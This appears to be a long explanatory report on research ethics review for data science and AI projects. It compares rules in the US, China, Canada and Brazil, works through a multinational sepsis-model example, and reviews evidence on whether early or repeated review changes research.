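The US has no general federal privacy statute. Review boards apply the Common Rule to some research, and separate privacy laws cover particular kinds of data. For hospital records the main one is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rule binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle records for them, whoever pays for the research. Before a hospital lets researchers analyse its records, it usually needs one of these:

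- written permission from each patient;
- a waiver from a review board or from a "privacy board", which considers only privacy;
- an agreement covering a "limited data set", which leaves out names and street addresses but can keep dates;
- de-identified records, from which the hospital has removed 18 kinds of identifier, or for which an expert has found the risk of re-identification very small.

A board can grant a waiver if the risk to privacy is minimal and the research is practicable only with both the waiver and the records. The board does not have to consider how the finished model will affect people.

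HIPAA also affects whether the Common Rule requires a review. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* explains that the exemption for secondary research covers analysis of identifiable health information if HIPAA already regulates that analysis. A hospital researcher can therefore be exempt from Common Rule review and still need a board's waiver under HIPAA. The project's only outside reviewers may then look just at privacy.

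HIPAA doesn't cover most fitness apps, shops or social media companies. State privacy laws cover some of them, but mostly apply to businesses above a certain size. These laws often exempt data that HIPAA protects and research that follows the Common Rule. Virginia's law also exempts universities and nonprofits. It relaxes some duties for companies doing research in the public interest if a review board or similar independent body approves and monitors the work. That body must consider whether the expected benefits outweigh the privacy risks. This gives companies a reason to seek a review even when the Common Rule doesn't require one.

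The US Congress is considering the Republican-backed SECURE Data Act, which would replace 22 state privacy laws with a national standard, according to IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Opponents argued at a House hearing in June that the bill would favour companies over consumers, as Law360 reported in *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. By September, experts thought Congress was highly unlikely to pass any such law in 2026 (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*).

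### China's trial measures of 2023

China has gone much further in requiring review. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), issued with nine other bodies, took effect on 1 December 2023. They apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals. A project needs review if it involves human participants, including through their personal data, or laboratory animals, or if it otherwise may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

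The credit project would need a review under these rules because it used personal data. A project that maps a refugee camp from satellite images might need one even if it identified nobody, because the map could endanger lives.

Each organisation working in a sensitive area of life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a committee of at least seven people, some of them from outside the organisation. The committee checks that the project has scientific and social value and that its risks are reasonable given its benefits. For projects involving data and algorithms, it also checks compliance with the laws on data security and personal information. The Alan Turing Institute has separate staff for privacy law.

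Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, must give reasons if it refuses, and can later suspend a project. In most cases, it rechecks approved projects at least once a year.

This is a broad form of societal review, but protecting "public order" can mean protecting the state as well as the public. A committee could cite public order to stop a project that would help people spread lies during an epidemic, or one that studies how citizens organise protests. American boards avoid that danger because they don't consider long-range effects.

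#### Projects that need a second review

Seven kinds of project need a second review by outside experts. Four are in biology and medicine, such as clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for treating neurological or mental illness. The other three matter more for data science:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications able to mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
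- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

The organisation's own committee reviews the project first. If the committee approves it, the organisation applies to the provincial authority or the relevant ministry, which convenes a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the original committee. The panel normally has 30 days to give its opinion and can approve the project only by a two-thirds majority. The committee must base its final decision on that opinion. After approval, it must usually follow up on the project every six months.

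The panel is independent of the applicant, which is an advantage over the Alan Turing Institute's process, in which the difficult cases go to the institute's own chief executive. But the panel isn't independent of the government that convenes it. It must also consider the needs of technological development, which gives it a reason to approve a project that a body concerned only with protection might refuse.

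### The AI measures of 2026

China now has a version of these rules specifically for AI. According to *Qingfeng Wuyu* (2026), a Chinese bulletin that reprints the measures, ten government departments issued them on 20 March 2026 and they took effect that day. They remain trial measures, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a guideline, but anyone who breaks them can face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

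According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the measures also require applicants to describe their algorithms, the sources of their data, the expected uses and the people the system is for. Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, control and reliability, transparency, accountability, and privacy. Under fairness, for example, they check whether the team has prevented "algorithmic exploitation", which is particularly relevant to delivery drivers and other people whose work an algorithm assigns.

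The measures refer to the 2023 rule, which requires an ethics committee for research in sensitive areas, and they let an organisation without a committee use a new kind of "service center". A center can review a project or carry out its second expert review, but not both. Geopolitechs' commentary states that every organisation developing AI must set up an ethics committee, which seems too strong.

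China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026), in *Strengthening AI science and technology ethics governance*, confirms that the three AI categories from the 2023 list still need a second review. A project can skip it if another approval system, such as the one for generative AI services, already makes ethics a condition of approval. The ministry says this reduces the burden on companies. The exemption is sensible if the other regulator examines the same risks, but a regulator concerned mainly with what a chatbot tells the public may pay less attention to how the system affects its users' health.

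The service centers are still at an early stage. In May, the ministry launched a pilot program for AI ethics review in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### Canada

Canada's three federal research funders set out the country's main ethics rules in the Tri-Council Policy Statement. The statement isn't a statute, but institutions must follow it to remain eligible for the funders' money. Their research ethics boards can approve a project, require changes or reject it.

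The policy statement is stricter about public data than the Common Rule. Research needs no review if it uses only information that the law both makes public and protects, or information in the public domain in which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. A post in a self-help group may not qualify, even if a researcher can easily reach it. The policy statement also warns that linking public sources can create new identifiable information, in which case the project needs review. Linking New York's taxi records with the celebrity blogs that exposed some passengers would be an example.

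For secondary use, the rules depend on how far someone could identify the people in the data:

- Anonymous information, which never had identifiers, needs no review if the project doesn't create identifiable information.
- Non-identifiable information, such as coded records whose key the researchers can't obtain, needs review but not consent.
- Identifiable information needs review and normally consent. A board can allow its use without consent if, among other conditions, the researchers need it, asking everyone is impossible or impracticable, and the use is unlikely to harm the people concerned.

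The middle category is the most useful for data science. A council could not take a university's project out of ethics review just by removing names from housing records, though in the US it often could.

Canadian boards can also consider the welfare of groups, including harms such as stigma and discrimination, which brings some societal risks into the review. It is less clear how much weight a board should give to future loan applicants who belong to no group in the study.

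Privacy law can require approval from an ethics board. In Ontario, for instance, a hospital can give researchers identifiable records without patients' consent only if a research ethics board has approved the research plan and the researchers have signed an agreement with the hospital.

### Brazil

Brazil passed its general data protection law (LGPD) in 2018 and a law on research with human beings (Law 14.874) in 2024. The credit project predates both laws.

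Brazil's LGPD lets a "research body" use personal data for studies without consent, but the body must anonymise the data whenever possible. A research body must be public or non-profit, have its headquarters in Brazil and include research among its purposes. A for-profit technology company therefore can't use this ground, whereas commercial work can count as scientific research under the UK's definition. For public health studies, the LGPD also requires research bodies to keep the data in a secure environment and take account of ethical standards.

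The LGPD still applies to public data, and anyone who reuses them must consider the purpose and the public interest that justified making them available. A university repeating the credit project could probably rely on the research ground, but a bank that adopted the results could rely on the protection of credit instead. Applicants could then ask for a review of automated decisions about their credit profile. This would give them some protection against being scored on who their friends are, but only after the decision had been made.

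Brazil's Law 14.874 of 2024 covers research with human beings at public and private institutions and sets up a national system of ethics committees. Most of its detail concerns clinical trials and its main aim is to protect participants, so it is a less obvious route for challenging a data project's effects on society. In 2016, the National Health Council adopted rules for the humanities and social sciences that exempted public-domain information and databases containing only aggregated, unidentifiable information. Researchers should check whether newer rules under the 2024 law have changed these exemptions.

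| | United States | China | Canada | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | Federally supported or regulated research with human subjects | Work with people, their data or laboratory animals, or with risks to health, the environment or public order | Research with people or their data at institutions that take federal research money | Research with human beings at public and private institutions |
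| Are existing or public data covered? | Often not: public data and records noted down without identities are exempt | Yes, if personal; some medical research on public or anonymised data is exempt | Coded data are; public data are if people expect privacy or linking could identify them | Personal data can be; the 2016 rules exempted public-domain and aggregated data |
| Does societal risk count? | No, if it is a long-range effect of the findings | Yes | Partly, through the welfare of groups | Only to a limited extent; the focus is on participants |
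| Who decides? | The institution's review board | The organisation's committee, plus outside experts for listed projects | The institution's research ethics board | A research ethics committee within a national system |
| How does review relate to privacy law? | A board can waive patients' permission under HIPAA; state laws vary | The committee checks compliance with privacy law | Some provincial laws require a board's approval before hospitals release records | The LGPD has a research ground, with ethical standards for public health studies |

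### A model trained in London, Boston and Shanghai

Suppose hospitals in London, Boston and Shanghai want to train a model that warns doctors when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hospital has records of 40,000 past patients.

The partners should first decide whether any records need to leave the hospital that holds them. Chinese rules generally require a government security assessment before sensitive personal data on 10,000 or more people is sent abroad in a year. Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted deals that give Chinese organisations access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even with the names removed. The US rules mainly cover commercial transactions and exempt some federally funded research, so an unpaid collaboration may fall outside them, but the Boston hospital would need legal advice before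 relying on that.

Federated learning is a simpler design. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the others only the changes to the model's numerical settings. This avoids pooling 120,000 records in one country. But the settings can sometimes reveal traces of the training data, so the partners should test for leaks and ask whether the changes count as personal data.

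Even with federated learning, each partner needs several approvals:

- London needs the Health Research Authority's approval, the hospital's agreement and a data protection impact assessment. If researchers outside the care team would see identifiable records without consent, it also needs an NHS ethics committee's favourable opinion and separate permission to use confidential information.
- Boston needs a decision from its review board on whether the study is exempt. It also needs a HIPAA waiver, unless it has patients' permission or uses a limited or de-identified dataset.
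- Shanghai needs approval from the hospital's ethics committee, an entry in China's national register of medical research, and an impact assessment under China's personal information law.

#### The Shanghai hospital's records

The requirements are probably hardest to meet in Shanghai, of the three places. The National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023) expressly cover health records. They require researchers to obtain signed consent and contain no general waiver for old records, so using identifiable data from 40,000 discharged patients may be difficult.

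Anonymising the records might exempt the project from ethics review, but only if the research harms nobody and involves neither sensitive personal information nor commercial interests. Hospital records are sensitive before anonymisation, and the commission doesn't explain whether they still count as sensitive once fully anonymised. *Challenges and Implementation Suggestions for Exemption from Ethical Review* notes a lack of regulations on how to apply the exemption. The exemption would be hard to claim if a company joined the project to sell the model.

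The cautious course is to ask the committee. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) stress in *New requirements and key points for review for research related to health information data* that committees should examine whether patients' information is adequately protected. A hospital that works with outside partners should also have a written agreement on how they will use the data and what will happen to the data afterwards.

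The model's autonomy determines whether the project is on the high-risk list and so needs a second expert review. A system that changed drug doses by itself would probably put the project on the list, but a warning that a doctor can ignore probably would not. The National Health Commission requires medical projects on the list to follow its own rules as well as the national rules for listed projects.

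#### The order of approvals

The partners could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on one protocol, including which data or model updates will cross a border.
2. Each partner's lawyers and data protection staff check it, since a ban on a transfer would change the design.
3. All three apply for ethics review at about the same time, and tell each committee about the other two.
4. If the model is on the Chinese list, Shanghai applies for expert review once its own committee has approved the project.
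5. They sign the data agreements and complete the registration. Training begins only when every approval is in place.

It makes sense for the other committees to review the protocol while Shanghai does, because Shanghai's two stages could take 60 days even if both finish on time. Applying to the committees one after another would let each learn from the last, but if the third wanted a change, the partners would have to take the protocol back to the first two.

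Under the 2023 measures, a covered activity with foreign partners must pass the ethics reviews required in each partner's country before it starts. If the Boston board finds the study exempt, the partners should get the decision in writing so that the Shanghai team can show that American rules required nothing more.

### When one committee approves and another refuses

Suppose the reviewers in Boston and Shanghai approve the project and those in London reject it. The rejection has no legal force in Boston, and the Common Rule doesn't require the Boston board to reverse its approval. But the three-way project can't start in Shanghai unless the London reviewers change their decision, because it hasn't passed the review required in one partner's country.

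London could revise the protocol and reapply, or withdraw. If it withdrew, Boston and Shanghai could submit an amended protocol for a two-hospital study. If Shanghai had refused instead, London and Boston could do the same.

Whether the partners should continue after one committee refuses depends on the reason for the refusal. If a committee refuses because Chinese law requires a form of consent that the hospital can't obtain, that is little evidence that the work is wrong elsewhere. But if the London committee refused because the model missed sepsis more often in patients with darker skin, or because someone could recover patients' details from it, the other hospitals would have the same problem. The partners should therefore give every committee the full reasons for a refusal, because otherwise they could drop whichever hospital had the most careful reviewers.

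A refusal is also much easier to handle before training. Once Shanghai's updates have shaped the shared model, deleting them from a server doesn't remove their influence, and the partners may have to retrain the model from an earlier version.

### When institutions accept each other's reviews

Within a single country, one board's review often covers several institutions. The Common Rule generally requires American institutions working together on a study to rely on one board. Brazil's 2024 law likewise assigns a study at several centres to a single committee, preferably at the coordinating centre. Canadian institutions can agree to rely on another institution's board.

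In China, the 2023 measures let the lead organisation arrange mutual recognition of ethics reviews, and the AI measures also allow it. For medical research, however, the National Health Commission requires both the lead and the participating institutions to organise reviews. At least two members of a participating institution's committee can confirm the lead's opinion through a simplified procedure, but if they disagree, the full committee must meet.

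Recognition is much rarer across borders. Canada's policy statement generally expects review at both the Canadian institution and the foreign site, if a suitable body exists there. The Common Rule allows federal departments to accept foreign procedures that protect subjects at least as well as its own, but a hospital cannot make that decision itself. China's rule on foreign partners requires review in the partners' countries as well as in China.

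One reason to refuse recognition is that the two reviews may have covered different questions. If Boston's board finds that the sepsis study is exempt, it hasn't considered whether the model has social value, which Shanghai's committee must do. Reviewers' local knowledge also differs. Those in London may know that some groups of patients rarely appear in the hospital's records, while those in Shanghai may know which patients would have to pay for extra tests after a false alarm. The Alan Turing Institute gives a third reason for reviewing projects that a partner has already approved, which is that organisations have different legal duties.

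These reasons justify a local check, but not repeating the whole review. Three committees could each assess whether the same statistical method works, then impose conflicting rules on how long to keep the records. It would be better if one committee reviewed the common protocol in full and the others concentrated on consent, local patients and local law. China's simplified confirmation is close to this, and partners in different countries could copy it wherever their laws allow.

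### Whether one data assessment can fit every country

Mougan and colleagues believe that their data assessment "can fit within data governance laws across different countries", but that ethics and data protection processes vary too much for common guidance. The sepsis project supports most of the first claim, because all three hospitals can ask whether the records contain the right measurements, whether they are clean and numerous enough, and whom they leave out.

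Sensitivity is more difficult because the tiers separate personal data from coded data in which people are very hard to identify, but countries draw the legal lines in different places. The same coded records could fall outside ethics review in the US and need it in Canada. In China, they would still be personal information if someone could restore the names. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that different laws may apply to a dataset but offer no guidance on complying with them. The partners could still use one scale, as long as nobody treated a tier as legal permission to move the data.

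Law can change the other scores too. If Boston removes all 18 kinds of identifier, it must remove the exact dates of treatment, but a model that predicts sepsis a few hours ahead needs to know when each event occurred. Boston could convert the times into hours since admission, or use a limited data set. Otherwise the records' score for appropriateness would drop from good to bad once the dates were removed. The partners should therefore use the same five dimensions but score the data that each country's law lets them use.

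Mougan and colleagues have not tested the claim abroad either, because all ten projects they scored came from the Alan Turing Institute's events.

Their second claim is right about procedure, because no single form could satisfy a HIPAA waiver, a Chinese expert panel and Ontario's privacy law. But much of the ethical content can be the same in every country. Chinese reviewers of AI projects ask about benefit, bias, human control, accountability and privacy, and Leslie's guide for British public bodies has questions on all of these. The hospitals could write one account of whom the model might harm and how they will prevent it, then add a section for each country on consent, privacy law and the body that decides. The shared account should cover societal risk in full, even though Boston's board may not consider it, because patients in Boston are subject to the same model.

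## Whether early review changes projects

One argument for reviewing a data project before it starts is that the team can still change its plans, which it may not be able to do later. An ideal test would be to review similar projects at different stages and compare what changed, but nobody seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from AI conferences, where ethics review happens at the end of a project.

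### What authors change after an ethics flag

Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, can flag a paper for ethics review. By then the authors have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues investigated whether a flag still changes the research in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). They used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers.

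Nishi and colleagues searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with flags, with the yearly number rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. The team then looked for later public versions. Because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors, the team read each likely pair and judged 446 to be resubmissions. For each one, they checked whether the authors had changed the part of the research that the reviewer objected to.

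| What changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as the data, model or experiments | 5 | 1% |

The authors changed the research itself in 76 of 446 cases (17%). Some removed identifying details from their data, added safety evaluations, or introduced consent or board review. In the other 370, they left the concern alone or mainly rewrote the text, for example by discussing harms at greater length.

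To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the others wrote about technical problems. In one case the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author who mainly wanted the paper accepted would sensibly have worked on the technical complaints.

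The team also invited 25 authors to an interview, but only three agreed, so the interviews can't show what authors in general think. One said peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. The third had recruited 5,000 participants for a new round of annotation, yet thought the reviewers' main criticism was about presentation.

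### Too late, or too little leverage?

The 17% figure is uncertain because Nishi and colleagues have no later version for about 1,400 of the 1,857 papers. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect, and Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed it. Flags would have changed or stopped 80% of the projects if they had led authors to abandon all 1,400, and 4% if they had affected none of them. Both extremes are implausible, but the true figure could be far from 17%.

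The study also leaves out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have changed their work during review. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag. Some flags were probably mistaken too, and authors who ignored those did nothing wrong.

Even so, the results seem to fit what would happen if review came too late. By that stage, rewriting a paragraph takes an afternoon, but replacing a dataset of people who never consented can mean repeating every experiment.

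The same objection might not have worked a year earlier. ICLR's reviewers see projects late, but they also lose their influence once the conference rejects the paper, and the next conference's reviewers may never hear about the flag. If lost influence is the main problem, the best remedy is to pass the flag on to the next conference. Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors disclose earlier flags in confidence, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check what happened. They also want conferences to require an ethics submission early in the research. That early review could lose its influence too if nobody checks later whether the team kept its promises.

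Early review makes researchers change something. *Ethical issues in research involving minority populations* found that a Thai university's ethics committee returned protocols for clarification or revision about as often as committees in Africa and South America, which returned 80–90% at first review. But a clarification may be closer to the 153 rewordings at ICLR than to the 76 real changes. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, which followed two medical protocols through a number of review boards, found that the boards' requests focused on the consent documents. A clearer consent form can matter a great deal to a patient, but a data project that reuses old records may not have a consent form to improve.

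Stanford's ethics review, which takes place before projects are funded, is closer to data science, but few of the researchers interviewed about it could name a concrete change to their project.

### What committees find difficult

Early review is subject to the Collingridge dilemma. As Stahl, Aucouturier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Knowledge needs of research ethics committees for the integration of ethics*, a new technology is easy to change while its effects are hard to predict, but harder to change once people understand those effects. A committee that reviews the eviction project before it starts can't know how many safe families the model will flag, whereas a reviewer of the finished paper can look up the number.

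The Ada Lovelace Institute includes late-appearing harms among six challenges for ethics committees that review AI and data science. Its evidence comes from earlier literature, eight interviews, and workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions. The six challenges are:

- Many committees lack the resources, expertise and training to assess these projects.
- Their principles come from medicine, where researchers usually meet the people they study.
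- Principles for AI research are still emerging, and committees don't apply them consistently.
- Projects with several sites or commercial partners face committees with different standards.
- Many harms appear only after the committee has finished its single review.
- Companies' own committees reveal little about how they decide.

Committees can struggle to find the right expertise because they need to understand both the technical methods and the field in which the team will use them. Even deciding whether a dataset is truly anonymous can take specialist knowledge. Members are often unpaid and fit reviews around their main jobs. Workshop participants called the work "thankless", and the few people with the right skills risk being given too much of it.

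Harms that arise late in a project are difficult for a different reason. The committee sees only the plan, but bias can enter when a team collects data, builds a model or uses it. More training would help members ask better questions about the plan, but they still wouldn't know the results.

Later surveys also point to the shortage of expertise. In late 2022, Stahl and colleagues asked 261 European committee members and other ethics experts what training they needed, and AI ranked high. More respondents chose broad applications, such as AI in healthcare (111), than a specific technique, such as machine learning (23). The survey went out through professional networks and asked about perceived needs, so it can't show how well committees review AI projects.

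Members and staff of health research committees in Tanzania reported little training on AI, according to *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*. The head of one committee's secretariat said most training covered conventional ethics and clinical trials. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 94% of the committee members surveyed expected special training to improve decisions.

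Adding data scientists to committees would fill only part of the gap in expertise. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* found many studies in which members lacked expertise in ethics itself.

### One proposal, several committees

Researchers could predict what early review would require of them if committees agreed with each other. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) tested whether committees do agree in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. With help from the Health Research Authority, they sent the same protocol to 12 UK committees whose members didn't know about the comparison. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies around blood transfusions, and would enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out.

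Nine committees approved the trial after the researchers answered their questions. Three rejected it because they considered the opt-out consent invalid. Two of the 12 committees chosen at random would have had a 41% chance of reaching opposite decisions. The true variation could be larger or smaller, because the Health Research Authority invited 88 committees and 27 agreed to take part.

All 12 committees accepted the plan to take the trial's data from electronic patient records, but they disagreed about consent. Training might not resolve that, since experienced people can differ over whether silence counts as consent. Gale and colleagues recommend guidance on opt-out consent, which would at least give committees the same starting point.

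Guidance doesn't always work, however. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a real counterpart to the three hospitals' sepsis project, an EU-funded study of the genetics of sepsis that observed patients without changing their treatment. In three countries, decisions differed between centres, and one country didn't let any of its citizens take part. Italy and Israel both had national guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently.

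These were medical studies, which committees have decades of shared practice in reviewing. Reviewers might well disagree more about data projects. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that committee members differ substantially over whether research on social media data needs consent, partly because some have much more experience of such projects than others.

### Reviewing a project more than once

The main remedy for harms that appear late is to review risky projects again. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests one review when the team collects its data and another before publication, with informal advice in between. Two or three years after publication, the committee could check a sample of projects to see whether the harms it feared had happened. DataKind already reviews its own projects in stages.

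The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes holding the second review at milestones that the team and the committee agree on in advance, such as the arrival of a new partner. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) propose matching the oversight of medical AI to the project's maturity and its potential effect on people. For the eviction model, sensible triggers would be the addition of school records, the first error rates for each group of families, and the handover to the council, all of which could happen between annual reviews.

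The team will know about these events before the committee does, so a trigger that relies on the team to report them is weak. It would be safer to make the next step depend on the second review. For instance, the university could refuse to release the model until the committee had seen the error rates. The Alan Turing Institute has a looser arrangement, in which follow-up is optional.

Repeated review also costs money. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that it could multiply the time committee members give, and wants institutions and funders to pay for that time and for outside experts. The cost depends heavily on how many projects are reviewed again. Suppose a committee spends six hours on each of 100 projects a year, or 600 hours in total. Reviewing every project four times, for six hours each time, would take 2,400 hours. A second review of three hours for the 20 riskiest projects would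 add only 60 hours. A funder could cover that time as part of the grant, but a university would have to pay for projects without one.

There are no results yet on whether continuous review works. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2022 that a few institutions had introduced it or were about to, and called for research on how it worked in practice. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a later workshop at the University of Oxford that recommended trying a "rolling review" of projects likely to change a lot, and then evaluating it. One reason was that the best AI technique for a study may change between approval and the start of work.

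Oxford's central committee was putting some of the workshop's recommendations into practice, including a specialist advisory panel and a register of AI studies. It was still monitoring applications to see whether a rolling review would help, so it had no effects to report. Some participants, though, worried that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk. Using a model to turn research findings into art, for example, shouldn't need review by a full committee.

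Oxford's register could make it fairly easy to test properly whether early review changes projects. Staff could record each team's plans at approval and later compare them with what the team did, much as Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of a paper. They could also choose at random which moderately risky projects get a second review, then compare the two groups to estimate what teams would have done without one.

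### AI tools for preparing applications

Software could save committees time by finding problems before researchers apply. Grohmann (2025), who heads the ethics committee of an Austrian research organisation, describes a prototype of such a tool for the social sciences and humanities in *EthicAlly*. A researcher enters a proposal, a field and a country, and Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, produces a report in 30 to 60 seconds. The report lists ethical problems and suggested remedies, and gives a risk score from 1 to 5. Grohmann intends the tool to help researchers prepare, not to replace a committee's decision.

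To test EthicAlly, Grohmann had ChatGPT write 25 fictional proposals, each containing an ethical problem. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward. The consent procedure looked sound, but EthicAlly flagged that patients who depend on someone for treatment can't easily refuse. The tool found the intended problem in 24 of the 25 proposals, including some written to hide it. The exception was a plan to give homeless people incentives to join the labour market, which Grohmann saw as an attempt to impose social norms. EthicAlly at first treated the plan as harmless, and Grohmann accepts that many human reviewers would have done the same.

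This is a good result on a narrow test. Every proposal had a planted problem, so the test couldn't show how often the tool would object to a sound one. The report on the surgeon listed six issues, and a long list is more likely to include the planted problem. Grohmann also didn't compare EthicAlly with human reviewers, although some ethics professionals from Grohmann's own networks tried it and liked it. Newer models would probably find even more problems. But the test didn't involve real researchers, so it can't show whether anyone would change a project after reading a report.

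Other tools seem much less capable. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary review by Kwon and colleagues of 42 applications for preparing submissions to review boards. Developers had trained only four specifically for that purpose. Only five could describe a board's role, the research it reviews and the standard consent requirements.

Tools that write the application raise a further difficulty, because an ethics form is useful partly for making the team think about who could get hurt. If software supplies the answers, the committee may get a fluent account of risks that nobody on the team has considered. Kusterbeck (2025) reports in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* that members of one American board received protocols in the wrong format and concluded that AI had written them. EthicAlly partly avoids the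 difficulty because it criticises a proposal that the researcher has already written.

### Delay and paperwork

Critics of ethics review argue that it slows research down without preventing much harm. The delay is well documented. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, review boards took a median of 38.5 days to reach a final decision, and the slowest took 139. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that lost an estimated six to eight months to the review process, and notes the extra cost of applying to each institution separately.

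The European sepsis study lost even more. In nine countries, approval took more than a month. According to *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study*, if those countries had been as quick as the others, the study would have gained 74 months of recruitment across its sites in the first two years. Because sepsis can be fatal, delaying research on it can also cause harm.

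Critics can also cite dangerous projects that committees have approved. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions a study that used facial recognition to infer people's sexual orientation. It passed ethics review because the images came from the internet and the work didn't count as research on human subjects. A dangerous data project can therefore get almost no scrutiny, even though a harmless medical study can wait months for permission.

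Much of the delay comes from having many committees review the same study, and institutions can fix that without giving up review. In the UK, one committee's approval covers all of a health study's sites. The 12 committees that Gale and colleagues approached took a median of 14 working days (range 4 to 33) from their meeting to a final decision. This isn't directly comparable with the 38.5 days, which may include time before the meeting, but it suggests that review needn't take months. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 31% of committee members and 21% of researchers wanted to keep a separate review at every site.

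Individual boards can improve too. In the University of Oregon's *2025 IRB/RCS Survey Results* (2026), researchers rated statements about their review board from 1 (describes it exceptionally well) to 7 (definitely does not describe it). Between 2023 and 2025, the average rating improved from 5.6 to 3.6 for having sufficient resources, and from 3.3 to 2.0 for offering information that helps applicants get approval. These are the opinions of researchers at one university, and they don't show whether the board protects people.

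The complaint that review doesn't prevent harm is harder to answer, because a project that a committee stops has no victims to count, whether or not it would have caused harm. Defenders of review have better evidence that committees change research plans, though many of those changes are to documents.

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the project. A two-week delay is hard to justify for a team that wants to sort photographs of plankton. The same delay to the eviction model would be worthwhile if the committee made sure that the list of families never reached the staff who prepare court cases.
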